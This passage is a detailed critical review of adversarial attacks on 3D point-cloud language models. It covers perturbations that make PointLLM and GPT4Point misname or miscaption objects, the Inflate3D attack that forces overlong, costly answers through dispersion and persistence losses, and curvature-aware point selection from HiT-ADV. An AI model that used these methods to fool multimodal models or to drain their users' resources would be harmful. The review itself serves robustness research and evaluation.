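The procedure also has no upper limit on distortion. An attack counts as a success even if it leaves an obvious bump on the object, so the success rate is the share of objects for which the search could fool the model with any amount of distortion. The average distortions are hard to interpret because Liu and Cheung don't state whether they averaged over all attacked objects or only over successes. Roughly five out of six targeted attacks failed, so an average over all of them would mostly describe failures that ended with hardly any penalty for distortion.

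As printed, the pseudocode returns the perturbation from the tenth round even if that round failed. Since the search converges on the boundary between success and failure, a program that did this would discard many successful perturbations. Success rates above 90% suggest that the actual program kept the best successful perturbation, or that the attack succeeded on most objects even at the heaviest penalty.

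### Results on naming objects

The search produced these success rates, in per cent:

| Model and attack | ModelNet40, untargeted | ModelNet40, targeted | Objaverse, untargeted | Objaverse, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM-7B, feature | 85.4 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 15.5 |
| PointLLM-7B, caption | 82.6 | 12.1 | 69.7 | 13.4 |
| GPT4Point-2.7B, feature | 92.9 | 17.9 | 93.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT4Point-2.7B, caption | 91.7 | 17.1 | 78.2 | 20.8 |

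The search discards objects that the model gets wrong before any attack, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate these figures. Liu and Cheung don't report how many objects remained. In other evaluations, PointLLM correctly named 53% to 55% of unperturbed ModelNet40 objects, which would leave about 1,300 of the 2,468 in the test set. If the attack fools PointLLM on 85.4% of those, the model would correctly name about 8% of the test set under attack.

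With 1,300 objects, chance alone could move a rate by about two percentage points either way. The 7.5-point gap between the two models under the feature attack on ModelNet40 is too large to be explained by chance. The 2.8-point gap between the feature and caption attacks on PointLLM is borderline, but the distortions also favor the feature attack, which had the higher success rate. It left a smaller Chamfer distance (0.018, against 0.038) and changed the curvature less.

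The comparison on Objaverse is harder to interpret because the feature attack distorted the clouds more than the caption attack did. Its Chamfer distance was 0.018 on PointLLM, compared with 0.010 for the caption attack, and 0.040 on GPT4Point, compared with 0.021. The feature attack beat the caption attack by 22 points on PointLLM and 16 on GPT4Point, but some of that lead may reflect stronger perturbations.

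Liu and Cheung therefore also ran the attacks with a range of fixed weights and plotted success against CSD, the measure of change in curvature. At equal CSD, GPT4Point was easier to fool than PointLLM with both attacks. The feature attack succeeded more often than the caption attack in every targeted comparison, but in the untargeted ones it did so only beyond a certain distortion.

A targeted success rate of 14% is low but well above chance. An attack that pushed the model to a random wrong category on ModelNet40 would hit the chosen one about once in 39 times, or 2.6%. The actual rates are five to seven times that.

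PointLLM's own naming errors also limit the targeted feature attack, but not the caption attack. The feature attack copies the target's tokens, so even a perfect copy would only make the model describe the altered object as it describes the target. PointLLM misnames nearly half of all ModelNet40 objects, and Liu and Cheung mention no check that it could name the targets. If it misnames the targets at the same rate, perfect copies would score only about 55%, and the 14.1% achieved is roughly a quarter of that. The caption attack did no better without this limit, so the limit can't be the main obstacle.

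In their targeted attacks, Liu and Cheung tried to make the model produce captions of randomly chosen objects, though they describe the goal as forcing "specific harmful outputs". The experiment tests whether an attacker can make the model describe a car as a building, for example. It doesn't test abusive text or dangerous instructions, which could be easier or harder to produce.

### Results on captions

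A caption describes an object rather than just naming it, so an attack on captioning can partly succeed. GPT-4 compares the model's caption with a reference written by a person. It lists the details in the reference, gives full or partial credit for each one the caption matches, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. An untargeted attack should lower the score against the object's own reference, while a targeted attack should raise the score against the target's reference.

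| Model and attack | Untargeted score | CSD | Ratio Γ | Targeted score | CSD | Ratio Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM-7B, none | 46.6 | 0 | – | 4.0 | 0 | – |
| PointLLM-7B, feature | 26.4 | 2.41 | 8.38 | 7.1 | 3.51 | 0.88 |
| PointLLM-7B, caption | 31.8 | 3.37 | 4.39 | 9.6 | 5.12 | 1.09 |
| GPT4Point-2.7B, none | 48.4 | 0 | – | 4.2 | 0 | – |
| GPT4Point-2.7B, feature | 9.9 | 1.93 | 19.95 | 17.5 | 3.02 | 4.40 |
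| GPT4Point-2.7B, caption | 11.2 | 2.67 | 13.93 | 27.7 | 3.90 | 6.03 |

A caption of an unrelated object scores about 4 points by chance, as the targeted baselines show, while a caption of an unperturbed point cloud scores a little under 50. The feature attack lowered PointLLM's score by 20.2 points, about half of the 42.6-point gap between its normal score and that of an unrelated caption. For GPT4Point, the drop was 87% of the gap.

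The same adjustment makes one targeted result look stronger. Under the caption attack, GPT4Point's captions scored 27.7 against the target's reference, more than half of the 48.4 that its clean captions score against their own objects. PointLLM's captions never scored above 9.6. But the attack on GPT4Point produced a Hausdorff distance of 0.22, far too large for the change to look subtle on a smooth object.

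In two of Liu and Cheung's targeted examples, the model at first described the objects as a black computer processor and a cartoon black car. After the attacks, it described one as a white building with a roof and a ceiling light, and the other as various animals, including a cat, a dog and a pig. The target caption for the building mentions a small white building with stairs, a square table and a square light fixture. The caption produced after the attack mentions the building, its colour and the light, but not the stairs or the table. If the judge lists those five details, the score is 60. If it also lists the building's size, the table's square shape and the light's square shape as separate details, the same captions give a score of 38.

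The ratio Γ in the table is Liu and Cheung's measure of efficiency. It divides the change in score by the change in curvature. For the untargeted feature attack on PointLLM:

Γ = |46.6 − 26.4| / 2.41 = 20.2 / 2.41 = 8.38

A high ratio means that a small deformation had a large effect on the caption. The measure is convenient, but it assumes that the score falls linearly with distortion, and scores can't fall much below 4. Once an attack has destroyed the caption, further distortion only lowers its ratio. An attack that cut the score by 10 points at a CSD of 0.5 would leave most of the caption intact but have a ratio of 20, the best in the table. Sliding points along a smooth surface also adds almost nothing to the CSD, because it hardly changes curvature.

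For untargeted attacks, the feature attack lowered the score further than the caption attack on both models, with less distortion on every measure, so the ratio isn't needed to compare them. For targeted attacks, the caption attack scored higher but distorted the shape more. It had the better ratio on both models. The plot of score against CSD also shows it doing better on GPT4Point, but the two curves are nearly the same for PointLLM.

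The feature attack is better at making the model misname objects and at spoiling captions, while the caption attack is better at producing a chosen caption. This is probably because the targeted caption attack directly raises the probability of the text that GPT-4 later uses as its reference. The feature attack aims at the target's shape, which the model may describe in different words. Its maximum score is also lower, since even perfectly copied tokens would earn only the 47 or 48 points of a clean caption.

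### GPT-4 as the judge

Every number in the two tables except CSD and Γ's denominator depends on a language model's evaluation of the answers. Xu and colleagues introduced this method with PointLLM, and the first author checked it by reviewing 50 of GPT-4's classification verdicts, all of which he agreed with. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, and the check covered only ordinary answers, while attacked models can produce stranger ones.

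For classification, Liu and Cheung prompt GPT-4 to judge whether two sentences refer to the same general category, regardless of colour, material, size or style. The prompt includes three solved examples, all easy to judge: two staircases match, two penguins match, and a car doesn't match a boat. ModelNet40 has separate categories for desks and tables, and for cups and vases, so an attack that turns "desk" into "table" could count as a success or a failure depending on how broadly GPT-4 interprets "general category". Any change of category counts as a success, so a vague answer such as "a white 3D shape" could also count. A vague answer is less dangerous than a confident wrong one for someone relying on the model, but both add equally to the success rate.

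The choice of judge noticeably affects measured accuracy on Objaverse, where the categories are open-ended. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PointLLM-R*, averaged the verdicts of four judges and found that PointLLM-7B answered "What is this?" correctly about 49% of the time. Iskandar and colleagues got 60% with a newer judge. On ModelNet40, where the judge picks one of 40 labels, the two evaluations differ by less than two points. Different rules for generating the answers might explain part of the Objaverse gap.

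Caption scores vary even more between judges. Chen and colleagues had four judges score clean captions from the same model, and the averages were 41.8, 46.7, 49.4 and 54.3. The 46.7 came from GPT-4 and is very close to Liu and Cheung's baseline of 46.6. The judges gave different scores but ranked the six models in the same order, which is reassuring for comparisons made with a single judge, particularly for large drops like those on GPT4Point.

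Small differences in GPT-4 scores deserve less trust. In Xu and colleagues' original comparison, GPT-4 scored two image-based models, InstructBLIP-7B and LLaVA-7B, less than two points above PointLLM-7B, but human raters who could inspect the objects found more correct details and fewer false ones in PointLLM's captions. The difference between the feature and caption attacks on GPT4Point, 9.9 against 11.2, is no larger, and PointLLM's targeted gain of three to six points isn't much larger.

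The score is also a poor measure of accuracy, because it reflects how much of the reference appears in the caption and is not reduced by false additions. In Xu and colleagues' test, PointLLM-7B's clean captions scored only 45, yet human raters judged 82% of the details in them correct. When the researchers limited the larger PointLLM to 20 words, its score fell from 48 to 44, although the human raters found its captions more accurate. An attack that shortened the captions would therefore lower the score even if every remaining word were true.

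Iskandar and colleagues avoid some of these problems by showing judges pictures of the object from several sides and having them count correct and false details separately. Three judges found between 2.8 and 4.3 correct details per PointLLM-7B caption, but all three found about two false ones. Using this method on captions of attacked point clouds would show whether an attack makes the model say false things or just say less.

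### What the experiment leaves uncontrolled

Liu and Cheung report no test with random noise. Sun and colleagues ran one for their output-length attack and found that noise alone lengthened some answers. Without such a test from Liu and Cheung, it is unclear how many of the 85% to 94% would have changed category after any disturbance of the same size. The reported Chamfer distances are large enough for this to matter, particularly on GPT4Point.

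A model might give different answers to the same unchanged cloud. Liu and Cheung don't state whether the models always chose the most probable next word or sampled at random. If they sampled, some objects passed the initial filter by luck and would have failed a second reading without an attack. The search then gives each object ten chances to fail. If each check had an independent 2% chance of wrongly recording a success, about 18% of objects would have at least one false success. Real errors would be less independent, because the same answer tends to get the same verdict, so 18% is closer to a worst case.

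These problems mostly affect the untargeted figures. Noise would rarely make a model mistake a car for one particular other object, so the low targeted rates are more trustworthy evidence of what the calculated perturbations did.

It is unclear how far results from these two models apply to others. GPT4Point was easier to fool than PointLLM in nearly every test, and poor ordinary performance doesn't seem to be the reason. Its captions for unperturbed point clouds scored slightly higher than PointLLM's, and *GPT4Point* reports that the model led PointLLM by 4.2 points in answering questions about objects. Both models use the Point-BERT encoder, but they differ in connector, language model, language model size and training captions, so any of these could be the cause. GPT4Point's Q-Former might pass on disturbances that PointLLM's projector dampens, or PointLLM's Vicuna might cope better with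 damaged tokens than GPT4Point's smaller OPT. Attacking the same encoder with each combination of connector and language model would separate these two explanations.

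## Attacks that make the model produce overlong answers

Inflate3D, an attack by Sun and colleagues, targets the length of an answer rather than its content. Its effect was largest on PointLLM with Objaverse objects, where the average answer grew from about 20 tokens to 128. Security researchers call this an attack on availability because it makes a system slower or more expensive to use.

### What a longer answer costs

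A language model processes its whole input in one pass but needs a separate pass for each token it generates. Every pass fetches all the model's parameters from memory. Sun and colleagues stored each parameter in two bytes, so Vicuna's 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes, and a 128-token answer requires fetching them 128 times. Each pass also rereads stored results for all the earlier tokens, so late tokens take slightly more work than early ones.

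That increase hardly matters in short answers, where time and energy grow roughly in proportion to length. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in models that take images as input, in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*. PointLLM fits the pattern too, using 42 milliseconds and 3.4 joules per token for clean Objaverse objects, and 44 milliseconds and 3.2 joules for attacked ones. The average attacked answer used 340 joules more than a clean one, about what a 10-watt light bulb uses in 34 seconds.

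The prices of a commercial model give a rough idea of the attack's cost. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* on 9 November that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, the 108 extra tokens would cost 0.43 cents. The customer also pays 0.41 cents for the 513 point tokens that represent the object, with or without the attack. The total would therefore rise from 0.49 to 0.92 cents, a factor of 1.9 rather than 6.45.

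*Chatter Attack* (2026), a study of text models, describes two kinds of victim: companies that provide a model, and users whose documents or code someone has tampered with. A person who downloads an altered 3D file is in the second group. The attacker pays nothing for the long answers but must compute the perturbation. If each of the 100 optimisation steps uses as much energy as one clean answer, making a single file takes about 6,600 joules. The victims' extra energy use exceeds this amount after 20 answers, so the attack makes most sense for files that models will read many times.

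Long answers delay other users only slightly until the server's memory fills. Modern servers process many requests together and admit a new one as soon as any finishes, so a long answer occupies one place without blocking the rest. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a server in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* on which half to three quarters of the requests were attacks that prolonged the output. Other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token and about 7% longer for each token after that. Delays become serious once the results stored for each token fill the server's memory, but Inflate3D adds little to what is stored. The average number of tokens in memory at the end of an answer, including the object's 513, grows from 533 to 641, or by 20%.

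A robot that runs its own model on a battery has less protection. If it needs an answer within five seconds, PointLLM has time to generate about 113 tokens, fewer than its average under attack. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that whether a slowdown becomes a failure depends on the growth factor, such deadlines, existing caps and how the system handles a late result.

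### The two losses

Inflate3D lowers two losses at once, both of the same form as losses in Gao and colleagues' image attack. The dispersion loss pushes the model's probabilities for the next token towards a uniform distribution, in which every vocabulary entry is equally likely. For a distribution p over V entries, the gap from uniform is

D(p) = log V − H(p), where H(p) = −sum over entries of p log p

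H is the entropy, which is 0 when one token has probability 1 and log V when all V tokens are equally likely. The dispersion loss combines this gap over every position in the answer. The persistence loss is the probability of the end token, averaged over the same positions.

A toy vocabulary with three words and an end token shows how the two losses interact:

| Situation | "jet" | "toy" | "white" | End token | Entropy H | Gap D |
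|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sentence | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| Sentence complete | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |

When the sentence is complete, evening out the probabilities lowers the end token's probability from 0.94 towards 0.25, which reduces both losses. In mid-sentence, the same change raises it from 0.01 towards 0.25, which reduces the dispersion loss but increases the persistence loss.

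PointLLM's vocabulary has 32,003 entries, so a uniform distribution would give the end token a probability of about 0.00003. A model sampling from that distribution would write about 32,000 tokens of gibberish before stopping. Inflate3D's published answers are fluent, so the attack can't have pushed the probabilities very close to uniform.

Making the end token less probable doesn't always lengthen the answer. If the model always selects the most probable token, cutting the end token's probability from 0.94 to 0.60 changes nothing. The model continues only when another token becomes more probable than the end token.

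### Removing the conflict between the gradients

To deal with cases where lowering one loss raises the other, Sun and colleagues use a method called PCGrad. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, developed it for training one network on several tasks. Let a be the direction in which the dispersion loss falls fastest, and b the same for the persistence loss. A small step s lowers the dispersion loss if s · a is positive, and the persistence loss if s · b is positive. The two directions conflict if a · b is negative. PCGrad then removes from a the part that works against b:

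a′ = a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) b

Suppose the attacker can change only two coordinates, with a = (5, 0) and b = (−2, 1). Then a · b = −10, so they conflict. Adding them gives the step (3, 1). Its product with a is 15 but its product with b is −5, so the persistence loss rises. The formula turns a into (1, 2), which is at right angles to b. The same operation turns b into (0, 1). The sum of the projected directions is (1, 3), whose products with a and b are 5 and 1, so both losses fall.

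Sun and colleagues describe projecting each gradient onto the other's normal plane, as in the original method, but their formula projects only one. In the example, projecting only a gives the step (−1, 3). Its product with b is 5 and its product with a is −5, so now the dispersion loss rises. Projecting one gradient therefore protects only the other loss. If Inflate3D also keeps only the sign of each coordinate, as standard PGD does, even projecting both gradients can fail. The step (1, 3) becomes (1, 1), which raises the persistence loss again.

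### Results on PointLLM

Sun and colleagues used 100 objects per dataset and capped every answer at 2,048 tokens. Inflate3D had the same number of steps and the same budget as PGD, but moved only the parts of the object that its semantic mask selected. The comparisons were Gaussian noise, random removal of 10% of the points, PGD, and NICGSlowDown, an older attack on image-captioning models. These were PointLLM's averages:

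| Dataset and measure | Clean | Inflate3D | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objaverse, tokens | 19.77 | 127.52 | 6.45× |
| Objaverse, seconds | 0.84 | 5.65 | 6.7× |
| Objaverse, joules | 66.45 | 406.50 | 6.1× |
| ModelNet40, tokens | 14.76 | 45.90 | 3.1× |
| ModelNet40, seconds | 0.65 | 1.88 | 2.9× |
| ModelNet40, joules | 52.45 | 139.27 | 2.7× |

The abstract gives 6.45-fold as the maximum increase in both length and energy, but energy rose only 6.1-fold. Sun and colleagues describe the effects of the other attacks and of random damage as marginal. That is fair for noise on Objaverse, but not on ModelNet40, where noise alone lengthened answers by about half. Inflate3D's answers on ModelNet40 were only twice as long as those produced with noise.

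The name "infinite babble" also overstates the effect, since the answers averaged 128 tokens, which is roughly one long paragraph and 6% of the cap. An answer that ran to the cap would be 104 times the clean length. The image attack *ChronoPatch* (2026) came much closer to its limit on one model, InternVL3, whose answers averaged nearly the full 1,024 tokens allowed.

### How much each loss contributes

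Sun and colleagues also ran the attack on PointLLM with parts of it removed, again on Objaverse:

| Version | Tokens | Seconds | Joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion loss only | 101.85 | 4.62 | 320.79 |
| Persistence loss only | 31.42 | 1.53 | 116.79 |
| Both losses | 124.25 | 5.21 | 336.17 |
| Both losses and projection | 127.52 | 5.65 | 406.50 |

The dispersion loss alone adds 82 tokens to the clean average, and the persistence loss adds another 22. Directly suppressing the end token achieves little by itself. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because each token depends on the ones before it, so if the model has written the same complete sentence as usual, it is hard to make it continue. The dispersion loss can change the sentence itself. This explanation is incomplete, since suppressing the end token alone worked much better in their own attack on the image model BLIP-2, lengthening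 its captions from about 9 tokens to 119.

The projection adds an average of only 3.27 tokens per answer, or 327 across all 100 objects. One object with an unusually long answer could account for that. Sun and colleagues nevertheless write that the projection "successfully resolves" the conflict and "unlocks the highest attack severity". Energy use also rose by 70 joules, but most of that difference probably comes from the measurement. Three more tokens should use only about 10 joules, and the version without projection used 2.7 joules per token, less than the clean model or any other version in the table. A convincing test would repeat both versions on more objects and report how often the gradients conflicted.

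### A minority of very long answers

The averages come from a distribution with two peaks. For many objects, PointLLM's answers stayed near their normal length, but for a smaller group they became much longer. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a tipping point beyond which the model keeps writing, and warn that a small share of requests could use up much of a system's capacity.

The 100 attacked answers contained about 12,750 tokens in total. If 80 of them stayed at 20 tokens, the other 20 would have averaged about 560. If five answers ran to the cap of 2,048 and the rest stayed at normal length, the overall average would be about 121. A few answers may therefore have reached the cap even though the average is far below it. If they did, the 6.45-fold increase depends largely on the cap and would have been smaller with a lower one.

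The share of objects whose answers at least doubled in length would be a more useful measure of success. The median answer length would also help, and it might be hardly higher than for clean objects. But an attacker with access to the model can test each altered object and publish only those that work. In the example with 20 long answers, those objects would produce answers about 28 times the normal length.

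The length doesn't change until the end token is no longer the most likely next token, which would explain the gap between the peaks. PointLLM's training may also contribute. The model learned from both brief and detailed descriptions, and the prompt in this experiment, "Describe the 3d model.", doesn't specify which to give, so some perturbations may switch the model from a brief description to a detailed one. One could check this by asking for detailed descriptions of clean objects and comparing their lengths with the upper peak.

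### Differences between the models

PointLLM and MiniGPT-3D were the most vulnerable of the four models. The attack also lengthened X-InstructBLIP's answers, while GreenPLM's resource use only about doubled. Sun and colleagues attribute GreenPLM's resistance to its lightweight architecture, which they say favours short answers and limits its ability to sustain long ones.

The models' sizes don't support this explanation. MiniGPT-3D, which the paper groups with the large models, uses Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, while GreenPLM uses Phi-3, whose smallest version has 3.8 billion. GreenPLM also has a different point encoder, trained by another method, so the attack may have disturbed its point tokens less. No experiment changed only one of these components.

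Sun and colleagues also used different prompts, asking MiniGPT-3D to caption the object "in short" and GreenPLM to caption it "in detail". Answers that are already detailed have less room to grow in relative terms. The published examples don't show whether this mattered, because the clean answers from both models are 11 words long. Giving every model the same prompt would be an easy way to find out.

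MiniGPT-3D's reported latency doesn't rise with the length of its answers. In a separate test with objects altered to attack PointLLM, MiniGPT-3D averaged 70 tokens on Objaverse and 61 on ModelNet40 but took 6.70 seconds on both. It also used more energy for the shorter answers, 616 joules compared with 583. If the experimenters ran several objects together, the longest answer in each group may have determined the time for all of them. With these measurements, longer answers from MiniGPT-3D can't be assumed to take proportionally more time or energy, as they do for PointLLM.

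### Whether the long answers are also wrong

Sun and colleagues measured length, time and energy but not accuracy. They do print one example from each model, and in all four the description changes along with the length:

| Model | Clean description | Description under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PointLLM | White toy jet in a cartoon style | Steel-grey spacecraft for interstellar travel |
| X-InstructBLIP | Tall wooden structure with a pointed grey top | White and dark brown furniture, perhaps a bench or stool |
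| MiniGPT-3D | Toy truck with a yellow body | Large brown container with a white stripe |
| GreenPLM | Red dragon fruit with a green leaf | Shiny red apple |

A toy jet and a spacecraft arguably have similar shapes, but the other three answers name a different kind of object. These examples are too few, and probably too carefully chosen, to give an error rate. Gao and colleagues measured such errors in their image attack and found that the longer captions mentioned many more objects that weren't in the picture.

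The dispersion loss is likely to cause errors. To write "truck", a model has to give that word a high probability, which the loss penalises. Once the model has written "container" instead, it goes on to describe a container, including what it might be made of and what people might store in it. Most of the extra text in the examples is this kind of speculation about materials and uses.

This makes Inflate3D partly an untargeted attack on content, like those of Liu and Cheung. The normal-length answers in the lower peak could be wrong too. If so, the length figures understate how many objects the attack affects, and a monitor that flags only unusually long answers would miss these errors.

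## Choosing which parts of the object to perturb

An attacker may move only the points where people are least likely to notice a change, or only those in the parts of the object that the model relies on most, where a change does the most damage.

Choosing the parts that matter most to the model can conflict with hiding the change. An aircraft's wings are probably important for recognising it, but they are smooth, so a dent in one is easy to see. A dent in the undercarriage would be harder to see but may affect the model's answer less. Liu and Cheung's attacks weigh both aims using a method from HiT-ADV, which Lou and colleagues developed to attack classifiers. Inflate3D selects points only for their supposed importance to the model, and Sun and colleagues show it selecting points on aircraft wings.

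### How HiT-ADV selects and moves points

HiT-ADV gives every point two scores. The saliency score estimates how much the point contributes to the correct label. It comes from earlier work showing that deleting a few high-scoring points can make a classifier fail. The imperceptibility score measures how much the curvature varies around the point, so it is high on intricate surfaces. The attack rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 and adds them.

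The attack adds each point's saliency and imperceptibility scores, so a high total doesn't guarantee that a point is both important and well hidden. Suppose a point in the middle of a wing scores 0.9 for saliency and 0.1 for imperceptibility, while a point on an engine scores 0.5 and 0.7. The totals are 1.0 and 1.2, so the attack ranks the engine point higher. But a point on an intricate, unimportant antenna, with scores of 0.1 and 0.9, ties with the wing point.

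From a cloud of 1,024 points, Lou and colleagues choose 100 spread-out centres by farthest point sampling and gather the 10 points nearest each one. They take the point with the highest total from each group, which gives 100 candidates from all over the object, and then keep the best 50.

Each of these 50 points, c₁ to c₅₀, gets its own shift δᵢ. Every point p in the cloud then moves by a weighted average of the 50 shifts:

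shift of p = sum over i of wᵢ δᵢ / sum over i of wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖p − cᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The width σᵢ determines how far the influence of a centre extends. In an example with two centres, the first moves up by 0.1, the second stays still, and a point lies 0.2 from the first and 0.4 from the second. If both widths are 0.2, the weights are 0.61 and 0.14, and the point rises by 0.082. If both are 1.5, the weights are 0.99 and 0.97, and the point rises by 0.051. Neighbouring points have similar weights and so move almost together, which prevents isolated spikes.

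The formula also moves points outside the selected regions. Because it divides by the total weight, even a point far from every centre moves, roughly as its nearest centre does. Lou and colleagues cap the widths at 1.5 and penalise smaller ones. In a cloud that fits inside a sphere of radius 1, a centre with the maximum width has a weight of at least 0.41 everywhere on the object. A smooth wing between two selected engines will therefore bend with them.

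Another penalty, the hide loss, links the widths to curvature. It is the cosine similarity between the widths and the imperceptibility scores at the centres, so it falls when intricate places have narrow widths and smooth places have wide ones. This allows sharper perturbations in intricate areas. Lou and colleagues call these perturbations more severe, but the formula doesn't include the size of the shift. A very narrow centre may have little effect. For example, if the other 49 centres have a width of 1.5 and lie evenly around the sphere, it supplies only about 3% of the total weight at its own position.

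HiT-ADV fooled PointNet on every ModelNet40 object with a CSD of 0.47, about half the 0.95 of the next-best attack. When Lou and colleagues removed one penalty at a time, the CSD rose to between 0.50 and 0.88. But CSD measures changes in the same quantity as the imperceptibility score, so HiT-ADV ought to do well on it. Three of the nine rival attacks did better on a measure of the distances between neighbouring points. Lou and colleagues didn't compare their 50 centres with 50 random ones, so it is unclear how much the search contributes.

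### Whether intricate surfaces hide changes

Research on meshes supports Lou and colleagues' intuition about human sight. *A Local Roughness Measure for 3D Meshes* describes visual masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. It includes an experiment with viewers and reports that rough regions hide geometric distortion much better than smooth ones. *Roughness-adaptive three-dimensional visuohaptic watermarking* reports that a hidden mark in a mesh could be 5 to 26 times stronger, depending on local roughness, and still go unnoticed.

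These results may not carry over fully to point clouds. Software draws a mesh with shading, which makes bumps visible, but a bare point cloud has no shading, as Wen and colleagues note. The imperceptibility score is also high in some places that aren't rough, such as the straight edge of a box, because the curvature there differs sharply from that of the flat faces on either side. People know how a straight edge should look, so they may notice a bend in one as easily as a dent in a tabletop.

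The closest study to a direct test on point clouds is of a backdoor attack. In *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided each cloud into 32 patches and altered the 16 with the highest average imperceptibility score. They showed 20 computer science students and graduates ten sets of pictures, each with a clean object and five altered versions, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely each version was to have been modified. Their attack averaged 1.53, while the next best, which alters the whole cloud, averaged 2.76.

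That is encouraging, but the two attacks differ in more than their choice of patches. To isolate the effect of that choice, Feng and colleagues also tried 16 random patches. The high-scoring patches gave a Chamfer distance of 0.00108, compared with 0.00129 for the random ones, and a success rate of 97.6%, compared with 96.4%. However, they report no viewer ratings for the random version, and Chamfer distance doesn't measure whether a bump is easier to overlook on an engine than on a wing.

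### Liu and Cheung's version

Liu and Cheung keep HiT-ADV's two-stage search and penalties, but their smoothing formula averages only over each selected point's nearest neighbours. If their code follows this formula, the perturbation stays closer to the selected points than in HiT-ADV.

Liu and Cheung don't state how many of a cloud's 8,192 points they select, or how many neighbours they smooth over. They also don't explain how they compute saliency, which Lou and colleagues defined for a classifier with a fixed list of labels. They describe their Chamfer weight of 0.001 as HiT-ADV's default, but Lou and colleagues' published setting is 0.1, which is 100 times larger.

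Selecting points costs the attack very little. In a test of the targeted caption attack, Liu and Cheung compared selection alone with no constraint at all:

| Model and dataset | No constraint | Selection only |
|---|---|---|
| PointLLM, ModelNet40 | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| PointLLM, Objaverse | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT4Point, ModelNet40 | 20.2% | 18.1% |
| GPT4Point, Objaverse | 23.9% | 21.7% |

Selecting points reduced success only slightly, while adding the smoothing reduced it far more. Selection may have had little effect because the search finds the points that influence the model's output, or because almost any large set of points would work. Testing a random selection would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

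### Inflate3D's semantic mask

Sun and colleagues did run that comparison for their own method, the semantic mask. It works in four steps:

1. Run the clean cloud through the model and record the state of each point token (the vector that represents it) after the language model's last layer.
2. Rank the tokens by the norm, or length, of these vectors and keep the top share, which is half by default.
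3. Look up the group of points that each of these tokens represents.
4. Let every point in at least one of those groups move, and freeze the rest.

The mask makes the attack less visible only by leaving part of the object unchanged. None of these steps is based on what a person would notice.

In PointLLM, tracing a token back to its points is mostly simple, because the projector converts each of the encoder's vectors separately. The exception is the class token, which doesn't correspond to any group of points. Tracing is harder in X-InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-3D, because their Q-Formers mix information from all the groups, so the tokens that reach the language model don't correspond to particular ones. Sun and colleagues don't explain how they built the mask for these two models.

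### Half the tokens and half the points

Since groups overlap, keeping half the tokens doesn't usually mean moving half the points. Take eight points around the rim of a cup, in four groups:

| Group | Points | Norm of its token |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| C | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8 |
| D | 7, 8, 1, 2 | 5 |

The top half of the tokens are those of A and C, which together contain all eight points, so the mask freezes none of them. If B's and C's norms were swapped, the mask would keep A and B. These share points 3 and 4, so six points could move and two would stay frozen.

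Feng and colleagues used 16 patches of 32 points, which would cover 512 points, or half of the cloud, if none overlapped. On average, the patches covered 452 points, or 44%. PointLLM's groups probably overlap more. If every point were in exactly two groups, a random half of the groups would free about 75% of the points. The same number of groups in a compact cluster would free fewer, because they would mostly share points with one another.

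Sun and colleagues don't report how many points their mask frees, but one can estimate it from the size of the perturbation. If the points that move travel equally far at every setting, their number is proportional to the square of the whole-cloud l2 size. The last column below uses this assumption:

| Tokens kept | Whole-cloud l2 | Chamfer distance | Estimated share of points moved |
|---|---|---|---|
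| 30% | 1.09 | 0.00018 | 39% |
| 50% | 1.31 | 0.00026 | 56% |
| 80% | 1.64 | 0.00040 | 88% |
| 100% | 1.75 | 0.00047 | 100% |

The estimates are a little above the share of tokens kept, as expected if the selected groups overlap and are partly clustered. The Chamfer distance rises almost in proportion to them, so a smaller mask seems to lower the average distance by moving fewer points, without making each shift smaller. An unfrozen wing would look about as disturbed at 50% as at 100%.

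### What happens when every point can move

A larger mask lengthens the answers further, but at 100% PointLLM stops writing sentences. Sun and colleagues print two examples from ModelNet40, a vase and a rear-view mirror, for which the model produced long strings of single letters, punctuation and scraps of code. They argue that such output is easy to detect, and that 50% is the best compromise between long answers and natural ones.

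They support this with Distinct-1, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which drops sharply above 50%. This score tends to fall as text gets longer, even when the text is normal. Doubling the length of a set of answers without adding new vocabulary halves its score. The plotted scores run from about 0.06 to 0.11, too low for individual fluent paragraphs, so Sun and colleagues probably pooled the words from many answers. Part of the drop may therefore reflect the extra length, although the two printed examples clearly show that some answers did collapse.

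The collapse shows that it is useful to limit how much of the object moves. Sun and colleagues also present it as evidence that the mask has to be semantic, but they would need to show that a random mask of the same size produces gibberish too. They report neither Distinct-1 scores nor sample answers for random masks.

### Semantic and random masks compared

They do report the length and cost of the answers with each kind of mask, both for ModelNet40's single objects and for ScanQA, a set of questions about scanned indoor scenes:

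| Dataset and mask | Tokens | Seconds | Joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, clean | 14.76 | 0.65 | 52.45 |
| ModelNet40, random mask | 42.85 | 2.25 | 148.46 |
| ModelNet40, semantic mask | 45.90 | 1.88 | 139.27 |
| ScanQA, clean | 22.30 | 1.20 | 107.48 |
| ScanQA, random mask | 69.25 | 4.63 | 431.67 |
| ScanQA, semantic mask | 91.64 | 6.67 | 633.82 |

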